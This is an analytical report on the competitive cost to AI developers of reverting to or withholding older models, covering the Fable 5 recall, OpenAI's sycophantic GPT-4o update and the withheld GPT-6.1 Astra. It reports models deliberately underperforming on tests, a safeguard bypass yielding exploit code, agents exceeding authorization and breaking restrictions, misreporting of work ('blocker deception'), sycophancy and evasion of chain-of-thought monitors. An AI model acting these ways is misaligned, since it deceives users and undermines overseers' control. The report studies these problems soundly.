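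In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the tests but did not repeat the comparison of sizes. They added results on these tests for several existing frontier reasoning models and announced that OpenAI would publish results for its future ones. This should help a developer check whether its older version is easier to monitor, since being older does not guarantee that.

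They also corrected a mistake that could have led a developer to revert to an earlier version for no reason. One test looks for models that deliberately underperform. In the later stages of a training run, the model had largely stopped doing this, but the test counted chance errors as deliberate, which made monitoring appear to get worse. The new method uses some of a model's answers to decide whether there is an effect to study and the others to measure how well the monitor detects it. The test then gave no result for the later stages, because too few cases of deliberate underperformance remained.

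A developer may also be able to make its newer model easier to monitor. OpenAI monitored a model more effectively by asking it follow-up questions about its answer, such as whether it had done anything suspicious, and reading the reasoning that came with the reply. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can improve monitoring, even in models whose reasoning had not been damaged beforehand. If the method holds up, a developer could see more of what its newest model is doing while keeping most of the model's ability. But the retrained model would be a new version and would lack the track record that makes an older model attractive.

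### A race in the laboratory

These results measure only lost work. Merali's participants earned money for their own output, and nobody lost business to someone with a better model, so the results don't show how much a person using an older model would lose relative to rivals. Measuring that would require an experiment that includes rivals, and few such experiments exist. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, note that there is little behavioural evidence on technology races in which going faster also adds to the risk.

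The experiment paired people and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units of money, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. However, a winner could lose everything, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

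The analysis covers 338 participants. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60, but they found no difference. They also measured each player's general appetite for risk beforehand, using a choice of gambles, and found that it did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe. They added the 10 per cent group later, and it had a much larger share of South African participants, which may partly explain its higher figure.

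The prize helps to explain why even a maximum risk of 90 per cent deterred so few people. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 units, with a 10 per cent risk of losing them, so the expected result is about 99 units. Giving the whole prize to whoever is slightly ahead makes small risks very attractive. Competition for customers is usually less extreme, because a developer with a slightly weaker model still keeps some of its business.

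In a simple analysis, players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. Each side's haste could have encouraged the other, or some pairs could have been more reckless from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often when both sides had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being behind was associated with an estimated decrease in Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test either pattern and looked for both only after their original predictions had failed. They describe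 the results as associations and do not claim that one player's choice caused the other's.

Even from a firmer result, we would learn little about how strongly competition discourages a developer from reverting to an older model. Every participant had a rival, so we can't tell how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI model can harm many others. And no player had to decide whether to give up an existing lead.

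## Market data: what buyers did when the best model was withdrawn or cost too much

For nineteen days in June 2026, a US government order kept Anthropic's customers from using its newest model, Claude Fable 5, so they had to use an older one. The order did not affect the models that rivals were already selling. This unplanned interruption is the closest available test of what a large developer loses in the market by reverting to an older model. Spending records from the following months also show how many buyers chose the best model once it was available again.

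### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations received it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

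Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive on the afternoon of 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its weaker models stayed available (Fortune, 2026), and the latest of them, Claude Opus 4.8, became the fallback. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the directive the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model.

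Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it followed a clear and transparent process set out in law. But it argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Every developer's safeguards have such gaps, and nobody yet knows how to close them all, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Anthropic meant this as a criticism, but a standard that stopped every developer would at least have kept them from losing customers to one another.

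Anthropic also tested whether older models could do what had alarmed the government. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write code to exploit the one in question. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the fallback model had the same capability that led to the recall, and reverting to it removed only whatever other dangers were specific to the newer model.

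On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for some US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging than before, so customers got back a slightly less useful product than they had lost. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and did less in coding.

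### Did customers leave?

The best public record of what American firms buy comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses. Ramp counts a firm as an Anthropic customer in any month the firm pays Anthropic by card or invoice. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) gives the figures for May, the last month before the recall, from more than 70,000 US businesses, and its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) gives those for June. The table continues to September and shows changes from the previous month in percentage points.

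| Month in 2026 | Firms paying Anthropic | Change | Firms paying OpenAI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| June (recall from the 12th) | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| July (return on the 1st) | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.23 |
| August | 43.8% | +0.34 | 39.8% | +0.09 |
| September | 43.8% | +0.25 | 40.6% | +1.12 |

(Some changes don't equal the difference between two rows, probably because Ramp revises earlier months.)

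Anthropic gained customers in June, the month of the recall, while OpenAI did not. Anthropic's gain was 1.4 points, down from 2.5 in May. But its gains kept shrinking after Fable 5 came back, so the recall can't be the main reason for the slowdown.

This is little reassurance to a developer thinking of reverting, because the number of paying firms is a rather poor measure of business. A firm that pays $20 a month counts as much as one that pays a million, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that 1 per cent of firms account for 80 per cent of spending on the two developers. A large user could have moved nearly all its work to OpenAI in June and still counted as a customer of Anthropic.

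The share of firms paying a developer, which Ramp measures, can miss large changes in the developer's revenue. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) cites people with knowledge of OpenAI's accounts who said its annualized revenue rose 35 per cent between the start of July and late August. The share of firms paying OpenAI rose by about 0.3 percentage points from June to August. Consumers and foreign companies, which the Ramp figures leave out, may account for part of the difference.

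Anthropic's revenue is therefore the better place to look for a loss. Hammond gives an annual rate of $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, and reports that growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's order, and then recovered. There is no figure for June. If revenue had grown by the same percentage in both months, June's rate would have been about $55 billion. If it had instead stayed at $47 billion throughout June, Anthropic would have earned about $0.7 billion less that month than with steady growth. This illustrates the size of loss that would fit Hammond's account. A loss of that size would include both Fable 5 sales that no company made and sales that went to rivals.

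During the two months, Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew faster in dollars than it had earlier in the year, but much more slowly in percentage terms. It rose by $9 billion a month from May to July, compared with about $7.5 billion a month between the start of the year and May. Revenue had grown nearly sevenfold since the start of the year, which implies a starting rate of between $9 billion and $10 billion. The most optimistic investors had expected more than $80 billion by July, but the shortfall does not seem to have deterred them. A funding round shortly before the recall valued the company at $965 billion, according to Fortune, and by August investors anticipated a stock-market value of $2 trillion or more.

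A second set of card payments, from Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), looks much worse for Anthropic in June. It covers the customers of a smaller financial company. Their total spending on AI fell by 39 per cent from May to June, then more than doubled in July. Anthropic's share rose from 47.6 per cent in June, when OpenAI had 49.9 per cent, to 67.9 per cent in July. These shares and totals imply that spending on Anthropic tripled in July, while spending on OpenAI still rose by about a quarter.

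This is roughly the pattern we would expect if customers held back spending during the recall and then returned. The fall in total spending also suggests that they did not simply move their spending to OpenAI. However, Slash warns that occasional large charges make its monthly figures volatile, so a few big bills could have produced the whole pattern. Slash also doesn't split the May figures between the two developers, and its July figures are hard to reconcile with the strong summer that Hammond reports for OpenAI.

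Chinese developers were the other possible beneficiaries. During the recall, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2, and its share price rose by 30 per cent. In *Fable 5 is back*, the security firm Immersive Labs takes this as proof that demand moves to whatever remains available. But the share price may have risen because the new model was good, regardless of the recall, and investors were betting on future customers.

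American firms did not rush to open-weight and Chinese models. Ramp tracks use of these models indirectly, by counting firms that pay for platforms that offer them among many others. The share of AI-buying firms paying for these platforms rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 5.8 per cent in June, about a quarter of a point a month. It reached 6.1 per cent in July, so there was no jump in the month after the recall began. Of the firms using these platforms in June, 93.2 per cent also paid Anthropic.

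Foreign buyers had more reason to leave, because the directive targeted foreign nationals and could have been reimposed on them alone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the affair gives other countries a strong incentive to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. Any resulting loss of foreign customers would take longer than a summer to appear and would not show up in US business spending.

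### Why the recall tells us less than it seems to

Judging by these figures, Anthropic lost some revenue in June because of the recall, but it permanently lost few, if any, American customers. Several features of the episode made the loss smaller than a developer should expect if it chose to revert.

Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days, so hardly anyone could have built a product on it or come to depend on it. The recall's effect on the market was therefore closer to that of withholding a finished model than to that of withdrawing an established one. Customers also had reason to wait, because Anthropic told them on the first day that it considered the order a misunderstanding and was working to restore access. A developer that reverted to an older model because it did not understand its newest one could not honestly promise anything so soon.

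The fallback model, Opus 4.8, was also about as good as what the main rival, OpenAI, then offered. It trailed GPT-5.5 by less than one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or under a month of progress. OpenAI had a better model ready, GPT-5.6, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit the release to vetted partners. General release followed in July. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, assumed at the time that all American developers had frozen new public releases until the government settled the matter, but the only restraint documented here is the one on GPT-5.6.

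The recall hardly tested the relative loss in the two-firm game, because a customer who left Anthropic in June would have found no clearly better model. Theory predicts that few customers will leave in that situation, and few did. If OpenAI had been free to sell GPT-5.6 from the middle of June, Opus 4.8 would have been nearly three months behind it, and the figures might have been different.

It also matters that Anthropic had no choice, because customers might well read a voluntary reversion as a confession that the company had lost control of its product, and nobody could read the recall that way. The order may even have been good advertising. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, published in August, calls Fable 5 "the model so good its release was briefly blocked by the U.S. government". On the other hand, a developer that reverts by choice can warn its customers, keep the old model at full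 capacity and choose the timing. Anthropic had to switch the models off on the day it received the order, which probably made the interruption more expensive than it needed to be.

Finally, too much else changed in the months after the recall for a clean comparison. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public in July, Anthropic released another model, Opus 5, on 24 July, and both companies later cut prices. If Anthropic had lost market share in August, nobody could have said how much of the loss was due to the June recall.

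### Few buyers used the best model when it came back

In July, customers could use Fable 5 again, and Ramp considered it the best-performing model on the market, but it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers pay for each token a model reads or writes.) Because Fable 5 was expensive, those tokens accounted for 11.4 per cent of what businesses spent with Anthropic. Hammond reports that the share of spending was still about 11 per cent in late August. This broke with companies' earlier habit of moving to the most powerful model as a matter of course.

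In Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, ranked first at 28.0 per cent, far ahead of Fable 5 (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A good many customers therefore stayed with the model the recall had sent them back to, although they were free to leave it.

These shares come from a different Ramp product, which firms use to manage their token spending. Its users are more technology-oriented than the 70,000 businesses in the table above, so Ramp suspects that Fable 5's true share was even lower.

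These figures allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic would have lost by withdrawing Fable 5 again later in the summer. Firms paid about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Anthropic's other models. If they had all accepted an older Anthropic model and bought the same number of tokens at the ordinary price, Anthropic's token revenue would have fallen by about 6 per cent. If they had instead moved all their Fable 5 spending to a competitor, revenue would have fallen by 11.4 per cent. The loss could have been larger only if some customers had also moved work away from Anthropic's other models. The estimate ignores subscriptions and the savings from no longer running an expensive model.

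OpenAI relied more on its newest model than Anthropic did. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, accounted for 25 per cent of the tokens that firms bought from OpenAI and 23 per cent of what they spent on them. If its users had left when OpenAI withdrew it, the company would have lost about twice the share of its token revenue that Anthropic would have lost with Fable 5. A developer evidently loses less revenue by reverting when few customers have adopted its newest model, for whatever reason.

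### Because they did not need it, or because of the price?

Investors and analysts told Hammond that demand was weak for two reasons. Fable 5 is expensive, and older models can handle most of what businesses want. Both explanations are probably partly true, but they have different consequences for a developer that goes back to an older model. If most buyers don't need the extra capability, they will stay, but if they want it and only find it too expensive, they will leave as soon as a rival sells it for less.

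Miles Clements of Accel, an investment firm with close to a billion dollars in Anthropic, favours the first explanation. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," he told Hammond. He may be right about most people, but a developer's income depends on the 1 per cent of firms that do most of the spending, and their needs could be quite different. Ramp's token shares support his view even for these firms, which buy most of the tokens and so count most in the shares. If they had badly needed Fable 5, its share would very likely have been higher than 6 per cent.

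In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that some businesses described choosing cheaper models as the default for all their staff because these still perform very well. Most of the growth in tokens sold has come from such mid-priced models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Spending is also shifting towards customer support, for which firms often choose relatively cheap models. Its share of business spending on AI rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October, according to a later edition of the Ramp data reported by Inc. Russia (2026).

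But buyers have not stopped using the best models. Ramp puts Opus, Fable and Sol together at 45 per cent of all tokens in its September report, down from a peak of 53 per cent in August but above the level at the start of July. A drop from one high month is weak evidence of a lasting decline. The group also seems to include every version of Opus, so its share measures demand for expensive models better than demand for the latest release.

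GPT-5.6 Sol best supports the second explanation, because buyers were willing to use OpenAI's strongest model when it cost no more than the rest. Firms paid slightly less per token for Sol than the average for OpenAI's other models, and it accounted for a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. Sol also cost about half as much per token as Fable 5. Ramp estimates that Fable 5 brought in about 75 per cent as much money as Sol in July, which means firms bought fewer than four Fable tokens for every ten Sol tokens.

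The rise of Opus 5 also fits this pattern. It is smaller and cheaper than Fable 5, and Hammond reports that by late August, a month after its release, businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5. Because Opus 5 was the newer of the two, its rise doesn't show that buyers are content with old models. Its buyers gave up some top-end capability for a lower price.

Price might matter most to the heaviest users. The top 1 per cent of firms spent about $7,450 per employee on AI in May, according to Ramp's June report, which is less than half of what an engineer typically earns in a month. Merali's results for office work imply that a model with a three-month lead saves about 2 per cent of a worker's time, worth $300 a month for an engineer who earns $15,000. Moving all of the firm's AI work to a model at twice the price would cost an extra $7,450 per employee a month. Engineers who give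 a model long tasks may gain far more than office workers, but even a 20 per cent saving would be worth only $3,000. A firm like this should keep the expensive model for the few jobs where the older one fails.

The median firm spent $11.38 per employee, and doubling that would cost only as much as a few minutes of work. Price doesn't keep such a firm from using the best model, so if it goes without, it probably sees no need for it. Each explanation may therefore hold for a different group of buyers. Heavy spenders matter most to a developer's revenue, and they appear to be the buyers who would use a better model if it were cheap enough.

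Several things besides price held Fable 5 back, so its 6 per cent is a poor measure of how much buyers value capability. The new classifier diverted some of their requests to the older model. Subscribers could at first use Fable 5 within their plan for up to half of their weekly limit, but after a short period they had to pay for it separately. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, which some companies cannot accept. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Hammond that this had hampered adoption. The article attributes the rule to the government, but Anthropic, in its statement of 12 June, described it as its own policy, adopted to detect misuse, and admitted that it carried "real costs for us with customers".

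Sales figures also don't measure everything a developer gains from having the best model. Hammond notes that advances in capability help a company attract the best researchers, and that investors increasingly see the top models as showcases. A developer that reverted to a less capable model might keep its customers but find hiring harder.

### How easily buyers move

At first sight, the data suggest that customers often change supplier. If they rarely did, a developer could fall behind for some months without much harm. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes a market with "low lock-in and minimal switching costs", and reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July. The table shows that in September OpenAI's share rose by more than a percentage point, while Anthropic's barely changed.

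But these figures mostly reflect new customers. Anthropic's share quadrupled in the year to April, while OpenAI's rose by 0.3 per cent, according to VentureBeat (2026). Many firms must therefore have added Anthropic to their existing suppliers or started with it. By Ramp's count, 52 per cent of the businesses that use either company now use both. A rapid rise in one developer's share is thus weak evidence that firms readily abandon a supplier.

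Firms that pay both developers may matter more than firms that leave one for the other. A firm with two accounts can move its work to the other developer the same day without signing a new contract, and Ramp's count of customers would not change. Ramp reports that switching between models is getting easier and, based on what firms have told Kharazian, that customers have the stronger position in contract negotiations. If so, developers will find it hard to get customers to commit in advance to staying through a reversion.

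Among the software companies and startups in Slash's payments data that spent a meaningful amount on either developer, only 15.4 per cent used both in July, down from 26.8 per cent in June. The July figure is probably so far below Ramp's 52 per cent because Slash counts a developer only if a firm paid it at least $100 in the month or made at least three payments, whereas Ramp seems to count any payment. Many firms may keep a small account with a second developer and do nearly all their work with the first. Without a figure for May, we can't tell whether more firms used both developers in June to insure themselves during the recall.

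A second account also makes it easier for customers to come back. Anthropic recovered quickly in July, as one would expect if some customers had moved work elsewhere or postponed it, and then resumed. Easy switching therefore makes a short reversion less dangerous but a long one more dangerous, because over a year customers would have many chances to find something better and little reason to stay.

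Falling prices are likely to make a long reversion even harder. Ramp reports that the average price firms paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Inc. Russia reports a further 21 per cent fall in October. Part of the drop comes from the growing use of cheaper models, but Ramp names price cuts on frontier models as a main cause. In July, Opus 4.8 kept much of its business partly because the better Anthropic model cost so much more. A developer that reverts to a less capable model when the newest models are cheap would not have that price advantage.

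## Case reports: developers that chose to go back or hold back

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because the government ordered it to. OpenAI has gone back to an older model, or kept one in use, at least three times without such an order. It rolled back an update in April 2025, restored an old model for its subscribers in August 2025 and cancelled the release of a new one in September 2026.

### The flattering update of April 2025

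OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model, after releasing it in May 2024. An update that began rolling out on 24 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

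The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The fault came from how OpenAI trained the update. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.

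Testing before the launch missed the problem. Automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI considered withholding the update as a result. It went ahead because the trial users were happy, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

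OpenAI gave up very little capability by reverting. Both versions were GPT-4o with different further training, and the company had thought the update too subtle to announce. It had made five major updates in a little under a year, so the reversion undid perhaps ten weeks of adjustments. The lost improvements included better use of memory and more recent data. The previous version was still handling all GPT-4o traffic on 2 May, while OpenAI looked for the cause.

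Rivals had little chance to exploit a fault that lasted less than a week, and the reversion gave them no new advantage. OpenAI mentions no loss of customers or revenue in its account. Its reputation probably suffered because of the update, not the return to the older version. In the two-firm game, the absolute and relative losses from reverting were both close to zero, so OpenAI had good reason to revert whatever its rivals did.

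Competition may have had more influence before the launch. OpenAI had to choose between trusting its trial users, who liked the product, and trusting members of its own staff who had a vague misgiving about it. A developer that needs to win users will tend to trust the users, but OpenAI doesn't mention competitors in its explanation.

### Users who wanted the older model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested, some because they had built their working habits around the older model and others because they were attached to its warmer manner. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users. It returned to their menus within a week, though GPT-5 remained the default for everyone.

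Only the subscribers who chose GPT-4o went back to an older model. GPT-4o was fifteen months old, and at Merali's rate of progress that lag would add about 11 per cent to the time an office task takes. These subscribers evidently thought GPT-4o was worth the extra time, or used ChatGPT for purposes that tests of office work don't measure. OpenAI gave up no capability, because it kept selling GPT-5 and using it internally. Its main cost was running an extra model.

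Rivals could not offer GPT-4o to the users who wanted it, because OpenAI had never published the model's parameters. They could offer these already annoyed users only a different chatbot. In this case, the risk of losing customers pushed OpenAI towards the older model.

Customers may welcome an older model for reasons unrelated to its safety, or even because it lacks a later safety improvement, so their demand for it is less encouraging for safety than it sounds. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and part of what people missed was the older model's eagerness to please. The users who rated the April update well in its trial had shown a similar preference.

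The demand also came from a small group. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu again on 13 February 2026, six months after bringing it back, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because only paying users had the option. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of paying users. Even so, nearly everybody had moved to newer models by then.

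### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the April rollback, OpenAI committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when trial users liked the model. On 28 September 2026, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The model was to succeed GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI had released at the start of September.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for reliably staying within its scope and authorization, or for reporting its work to the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, which draws on Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it had done. The model also occasionally carried on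 with a task without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which OpenAI defines as giving up when a task becomes difficult. For example, a model asked to finish a report may find that it can't access a database it needs. It can stop and say so, which may look lazy if there was an easy, permitted workaround. Or it can log in with a password it finds in someone's files, which finishes the report but exceeds its authorization. Training a model to persist may make it more likely to use the password. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

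Competition probably pushes developers to favour persistence in this trade-off. Customers notice at once when a model gives up, and they can try the same task on a rival model. But they may never find out that a model used a password it shouldn't have, especially if it also misreports what it did.

#### How much OpenAI gave up, and for how long

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after it called off GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than intended for a better flagship.

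The new model's scores help show how much capability they went without in the meantime. The firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests of AI models into an index. The table gives the index's November results, from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
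| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 57 |

If GPT-6.1 Astra was no better than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave up at most five points on this index by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was behind both Google and Anthropic, and five more points would have put it slightly ahead of Google but still behind Anthropic.

An index can understate the losses on particular kinds of work. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, reports that Basis, an accounting start-up that tested GPT-6.2 Astra early, halved its average time for long accounting jobs. Early testers may be unusually enthusiastic, and GPT-6.1 Astra might not have done as well. But the saving is far larger than the few per cent that Merali's experiments imply for a short lag, and it fits the expectation that firms lose most on long tasks when they have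 to use an older model.

#### Rivals did not wait

Mynavi News reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra, then still OpenAI's best model, on the Artificial Analysis index and cost less per token at launch, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the industry needed to slow down, and Altman had endorsed the idea. But neither company had promised to withhold releases if the other did, and only OpenAI held back.

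OpenAI reduced its loss by withholding only one model. The day after the announcement, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 October, gives safety results for updated versions of two other models. Buyers who mainly wanted a lower price therefore had something new to buy, and the earlier market data suggest there are many such buyers.

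The publicly visible losses are a few weeks in third place and a delayed launch. OpenAI may also have recovered part of its investment, because it hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. It charged 20 per cent less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps partly because of pressure from Google's cheaper model. But the new model also used fewer tokens, so OpenAI might have lowered the price anyway.

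Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn would also have been unusually risky for OpenAI. That summer, its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI had also just halted training of its most powerful models because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions, although the company said the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was separate. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. If a newly released model had then exceeded its authorization in public, the damage to OpenAI could easily have been greater than the loss from a short delay. Without these events, the same fault might not have stopped the launch.

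#### What the successor was like

GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly solve the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is close to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, covers the fault in a separate section and calls it "blocker deception". In at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

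If the reporting was honest, OpenAI's customers might have been better off with the older flagship. OpenAI published a comparison of the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which fits two explanations. The new model may still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI, with two rivals ahead of it, may have accepted in November something close to what it had refused in September.

OpenAI seems to have made GPT-6.2 Astra more cautious about staying within scope. Its guide for developers warns that the model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation if the user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The guide also offers wording that tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to ask before doing anything destructive. Customers who find the model too hesitant can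 use this wording to restore some of its persistence, and each faces its own competitors when deciding how far to go.

### Why public cases make going back look cheap

OpenAI lost little in any of these cases, but the cases are a biased sample. Developers revert when they expect to lose little by it, and a developer that considers reverting and decides against it has no reason to tell anybody.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a developer has ten occasions to revert, and the gain in safety is worth 4 to it each time. The total loss from reverting, absolute plus relative, is 1 on the first occasion, 2 on the second, and so on up to 10. The developer reverts on the three occasions when the loss is below 4. Outsiders see only these three and calculate an average loss of 2, but the average over all ten is 5.5. The stronger the competition, the more high-loss cases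 outsiders miss.

The April update is a rare exception because OpenAI disclosed that it had considered withholding the update and decided against it. OpenAI disclosed this only after the launch had gone wrong publicly, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. If the flattery had been a little less obvious, the company would probably not have disclosed its testers' doubts.

These cases also provide little evidence about withdrawing a model that customers depend on. Customers had the flattering update for only four or five days. They never had GPT-6.1 Astra, so withholding it did not disrupt any products or work.

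When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which people had used for more than a year, with a more capable model, users objected strongly enough to make the company reverse its decision. A developer that replaced an equally familiar model with a weaker one would probably meet more resistance, especially from firms whose products the weaker model could not support. Some developers have promised in advance to withdraw a model under certain conditions, but none of these three cases tested such a promise.

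Some reversions in which the developer gave up little must also be missing from the record. OpenAI did not announce the April update beforehand, and a developer that changes a model without notice can reverse the change the same way. Outsiders also don't hear about a model that a developer drops before promising it to customers, though OpenAI could hardly have hidden what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release within weeks. But quiet reversions are likely to involve small changes, since users would notice a large loss of capability, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would behave when it had a lot to lose.

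System cards partly solve the problem because they list faults the developer knew about when it released the model, such as the increase in unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2 Astra. Counting these faults over several years, and comparing the counts with how far ahead or behind the developer was at each launch, could show whether developers accept more faults when they are behind. The counts would not show whether anyone inside the company had argued for keeping the older model.

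## Written commitments: promises to withdraw a model, and exceptions for competition

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, which are policies on what safeguards each risk requires before a developer trains or releases a model. Developers write these policies before they know how dangerous their next model will be or how close their rivals will be, so the wording is some evidence of how much competitive loss they expect they could bear. For a time, Anthropic's framework included a promise to go back to a weaker model.

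### Anthropic's promise to replace a model

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic committed to testing existing models as well as new ones, which means it could find that a model already on sale had passed a threshold.

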